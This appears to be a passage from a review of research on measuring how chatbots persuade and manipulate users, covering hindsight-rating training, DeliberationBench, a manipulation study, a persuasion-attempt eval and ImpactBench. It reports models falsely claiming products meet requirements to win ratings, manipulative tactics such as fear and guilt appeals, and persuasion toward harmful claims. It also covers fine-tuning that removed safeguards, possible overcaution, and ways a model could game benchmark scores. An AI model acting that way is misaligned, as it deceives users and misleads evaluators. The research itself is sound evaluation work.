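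Some changes that raise the score would also improve the model. When Costello and colleagues told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its success in promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its success in arguing against them stayed about the same. A lab that gave its model this instruction would protect correct beliefs without making the model much worse at correcting false ones.

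Refusals are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory, which is good behaviour but leaves testers with few false arguments to study. The model could still make a mistake about a tax rule and defend it persuasively. Researchers would have to test it on its own errors, or ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse.

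## What can be measured when there is no answer key, or the truth comes out later?

Researchers can measure the retention and correction rates only on questions with known answers. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy finds out only later whether the advice was good, and someone who asks whether the United States should adopt ranked-choice voting may never find out. Researchers can still ask people to rate advice once they have seen its results. For political questions, researchers can compare a model's influence with that of an organised public debate, and on any subject they can examine how the model behaves.

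### Rating advice after seeing the result

The rating people give at the end of a conversation depends on how well they expect the advice to turn out, and the chatbot supplied much of the information behind that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed training models on ratings given in hindsight instead. (The letters stand for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

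Their main test was a shopping task. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of three products, such as televisions. The shopper has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the features and has to ask about them before buying one product or none. The researchers scored each decision by its "true utility".

| Shopper's decision | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement | −1 |
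| Buys a product that does | lowest price of any suitable product ÷ price paid |

If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and the shopper pays $1,000 for another one, the true utility is 0.8.

During training, a larger language model played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations. In one version it chose straight after the shopper's decision (immediate ratings), and in the other it first simulated what the shopper would discover after the purchase (hindsight ratings). Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero, whereas training on hindsight ratings raised both. In one case, where none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the model trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

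Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of model with 200 people, who each worked through one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the advice after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the advice again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
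|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second satisfaction rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were too close to show which model was better. They differed by 0.05, about a third of the standard error (0.14 with 100 people per model). People who liked the hindsight-trained model's advice tended to have made better purchases, and the reported p-value implies a correlation of about 0.34. For the model trained on immediate ratings, the correlation was only about 0.07 in magnitude, well within chance. Training on those ratings had apparently removed most of the information they carried about purchase quality, as Goodhart's law would predict.

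The purchases were imaginary, though, and participants picked questions from a short menu and read replies prepared in advance. The human test also left out the untrained model, so it can't show how much the immediate ratings worsened advice for real people.

A larger difficulty is that the shopping task has an answer key, the hidden table of features, which let the researchers confirm that hindsight helped. The outcome of advice about a pension or a career may not be known for decades, so a developer would have to rely on simulated outcomes that nobody can check.

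Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulator removes the reward for raising false hopes, because it can simulate what happens after the purchase without using the conversation. A persuasive lie about a television can't make the simulated television work any better. But the outcome still depends on what the shopper buys. If the simulation wrongly left out one brand's breakdowns, the chatbot would earn high ratings by steering people to that brand.

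Ratings given in hindsight also don't capture good choices that people didn't make. Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly talked a shopper out of buying the cheapest suitable television, the shopper would lose a full point of utility and not know to complain. A company that relied on second ratings could therefore produce an overcautious model.

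The benefits extended beyond shopping. On separate hallucination tests, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on hindsight 0.50 and the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43. Both versions had trained only on shopping conversations.

### Comparing a chatbot with public deliberation

Hindsight can't settle most policy questions, because people who see the same results of a tax reform may still disagree about whether it was a good idea. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead compares chatbots with deliberative polls. The organisers of such a poll ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then ask for their views again.

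Hewitt and colleagues took the results of four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, energy, voting and chatbot behaviour. They had 4,088 people in the United States rate the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talk to one of six models, and rate the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest discussed travel. Unlike in most experiments on AI persuasion, the researchers did not tell the models to argue for a side.

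About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This link was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence is broadly good for users' understanding.

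Deliberation also shrank the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points in the original polls. After the conversations with chatbots, the gap was practically unchanged (+0.03), and the overall spread of opinion grew slightly, though not clearly more than in the travel group. One possible reason is sycophancy, since a chatbot may agree with a user more readily than a political opponent would, but the experiment did not test this.

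Participants' ratings of the models were a poor guide to the models' influence. Participants found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities. A leaderboard built on these ratings would have separated the models, even though the experiment detected little difference in how the six models changed people's views.

Deliberation is appealing as a standard because people can accept the procedure without agreeing in advance on the right conclusion. Participants in such polls also tend to become better informed. But somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, and the results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A model that told users about such a change could move them away from the deliberators'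 conclusion and get a lower score for giving accurate information.

The comparison is also a poor measure of how strongly a model influences people. Suppose deliberation changed support for three proposals by +1.0, +0.2 and −0.6 points. A model that produced twice the change on every proposal, or a tenth of it, would correlate perfectly with deliberation.

The comparison also can't show whether the model was honest. A chatbot could use invented statistics to win support for a proposal that deliberators had supported for good reasons, and the two shifts would match. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A bad score may be more useful, because it helps identify conversations that somebody should read. Hewitt and colleagues would be especially concerned about a divergence that benefits the company behind the model, which could well happen here because half of the 12 topics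 concern chatbots.

### Manipulating and succeeding

Evaluators can assess a model's behaviour without knowing the right answer. If a chatbot tries to frighten someone into supporting a farm subsidy, a reader can recognise the tactic without having a view on subsidies. Google DeepMind's Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, as opposed to giving them evidence they can examine. They measured separately how often a model manipulates and how often people change their minds.

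Researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning the user's support for a policy, and tested it with two sets of instructions. One set told it to use particular manipulative tactics. The other told it to pursue the goal without deceiving the user or inventing information. An LLM judge then checked the model's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative instructions and in 8.8% under the other set.

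The manipulative version used these tactics more than three times as often but was seldom more effective.

| Subject | Did the manipulative instructions change more minds than the other instructions? |
|---|---|
| Public policy | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened a view they already leaned towards, but no more reversed one |
| Health | More people reversed their view |

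The researchers also measured whether participants took actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a promised bonus of about $3 to support a fictitious campaign group. In finance, both versions of the model got more people to invest their bonus than reading one-sided cards did, with no clear difference between the two versions.

One reason for the mismatch is that a model can persuade without manipulating. In the political conversations described earlier, supplying a lot of information worked best. Some manipulative tactics may also backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

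The measure of success also counts every change of mind, whether the model used threats or good evidence. A model could therefore score high on changing minds because it explained a policy well. Another model could score high on manipulation because it made clumsy threats that nobody took seriously. Akbulut and colleagues still consider the second model harmful because it tried to undermine people's judgement.

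Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, count only attempts to persuade. They reason that an argument that fails with one person may work on another, and that a model can produce huge numbers of arguments cheaply. If one message in 10,000 succeeded, a million messages would win over 100 people. Counting attempts also lets researchers test topics on which it would be wrong to persuade a real person, such as joining a terrorist group.

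In Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval, GPT-4o plays a person who thinks a claim is probably false. The model being tested is told to convince that person, and GPT-4o also judges whether each message is an attempt to do so. The 600 claims range from harmless facts to incitement to violence. All ten models tried to persuade on every harmless claim. On the most harmful ones, Claude Opus 4 tried in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in most. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, which cut its refusal rate on the most harmful subjects from 10–40% to 0–3%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

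The judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample of messages, but it could not reliably measure how strongly a model was trying to persuade. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade at one of three strengths, the judge identified the correct strength 58% of the time. On a 100-point scale, it was right 2% of the time. The researchers therefore record only whether each message is an attempt to persuade, so a gentle suggestion counts the same as relentless pressure.

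Because the models were told to persuade, the test mostly measures whether they obey harmful requests. A chatbot that refuses every such request could still push its own mistaken answer about a tax rule in an ordinary conversation. The test also counts persuasion attempts regardless of whether the claim is true, so a model could bring its count to zero by never trying to correct anyone.

### Public scorecards

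The studies so far are research papers, which few chatbot users will read. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe a public website that ranks models by how well they treat people. Its 809 metrics come from 26 sources. Some describe good behaviour, such as encouraging a student to work through a problem, and a model passes if the judge finds that behaviour in the conversation. Others describe harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery, and a model passes if the judge doesn't find it.

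Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, and ten models went through all of them:

809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

In each test, a language model plays a user who tries to provoke a failure in a conversation of up to six turns. The tested chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for harmful behaviour. Because the simulated users try to provoke failures, the second figure doesn't show how often chatbots harm people in ordinary conversations.

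The models did worst at supporting learning, where they showed the desirable behaviour in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful one in 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay, and a real student might have given that conversation a thumbs-up.

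Some of the worst results may come from the test itself. All ten models failed every time on one set of harmful behaviours, those that intrude on users' plans. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to check the grading before blaming the models.

They also compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. The judge agreed with the majority of experts 83.3% of the time, but only on the four metrics that several experts had rated. Each expert rated nine conversations per metric, so the figure probably rests on 36 conversations, which would give it a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The experts often disagreed with one another, with two experts giving the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric. The judge gets full credit for agreeing with the majority even when the experts split three to two.

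GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge and Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and both were also among the ranked models. Other OpenAI and Anthropic models helped write the metrics and scenarios. The four OpenAI and Anthropic models in the ranking took the top four places for desirable behaviour. They may be better, but a judge might also favour answers that resemble its own. Repeating the grading with a judge from another company would help to separate these explanations. The researchers repeated 240 of the judgements twice, but with the same judge, which gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of cases.

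Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that ImpactBench measures behaviour thought to affect people, without measuring the effects or observing what any real user believes. A six-turn conversation also can't show slower changes, such as growing trust in the chatbot or the gradual loss of a skill.

Other public tools have the same gap. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents software and a website that use AI annotators to measure the personality traits that models display and that pairwise votes encourage. This could help a developer notice that votes encourage enthusiasm, for instance, but it wouldn't show whether users believed the enthusiastic answers. Arena's Alignment Index measures misconduct by AI agents, but misconduct doesn't always involve persuasion, and a well-behaved agent can still give convincing wrong answers.

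### When a lab trains on the score

The table compares what the five main tests observe.

| Test | Who talks to the model? | What does it count? | Does it record people's views before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 200 people | Satisfaction, regret and quality of purchases | No |
| Hewitt and colleagues | 4,088 people | Shifts in average opinion | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | About 6,700 of the 10,101 participants (the rest read cards) | Manipulative replies, changed views and actions | Yes |
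| Kowal and colleagues | A simulated person | Attempts to persuade | No |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Simulated users | Desirable and harmful behaviour | No |

A model may behave differently with simulated users than with real people. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative tactics were more common in the public policy conversations they simulated than in those with real participants, presumably because the simulated users gave the model more occasion to use them. A ranking based on simulated conversations would still be useful if simulation changed every model's behaviour by the same amount, but nobody has shown that it does.

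All the tests except the deliberation and shopping ones also rely on a language model to judge behaviour, and people don't always agree on which behaviour is good. In one of ImpactBench's conversations, a frustrated user demanded a definite answer about a job offer that would mean moving away from family. GPT-5.6 Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." The researchers treat this as a failure because the model took over the user's decision, but some users would call it a straight answer to a direct question.

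Differences in values can also change the ranking, even when everyone agrees on the individual verdicts. ImpactBench normally weights each conversation equally, so sources with many metrics count for more. GPT-5.6 Luna then ranks second of the ten models at avoiding harmful behaviour. If each source counts equally instead, it ranks fourth. The website condenses the results into letter grades. Luna gets a B− for 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69, so a company could easily feel pressure to gain two hundredths of a point.

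Researchers disagree about whether companies should train on such scores. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could build measures of autonomy, learning and dependence into training. That might produce real improvements, such as a chatbot that explains a problem before solving it. But the chatbot might also learn to add "What do you think?" before writing a student's whole essay, if that were enough to raise its score.

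Hewitt and colleagues warn against using their benchmark as a training target. A company that knew the deliberative poll results could train its model to shift users' opinions in the same directions by any method that worked. The model would then match the results of public deliberation almost perfectly, but it would also be better at political persuasion.

Researchers in the shopping study trained the model on a simulated shopper's ratings, then tested it with real people and checked their purchases against the table of features. Using a different measure for the final test is a partial safeguard, because if the model had only learned to please the simulated shopper, its true utility with real people should have stayed low. A lab could similarly train on automated scores and keep a human experiment, with questions not used in training, for the final check.
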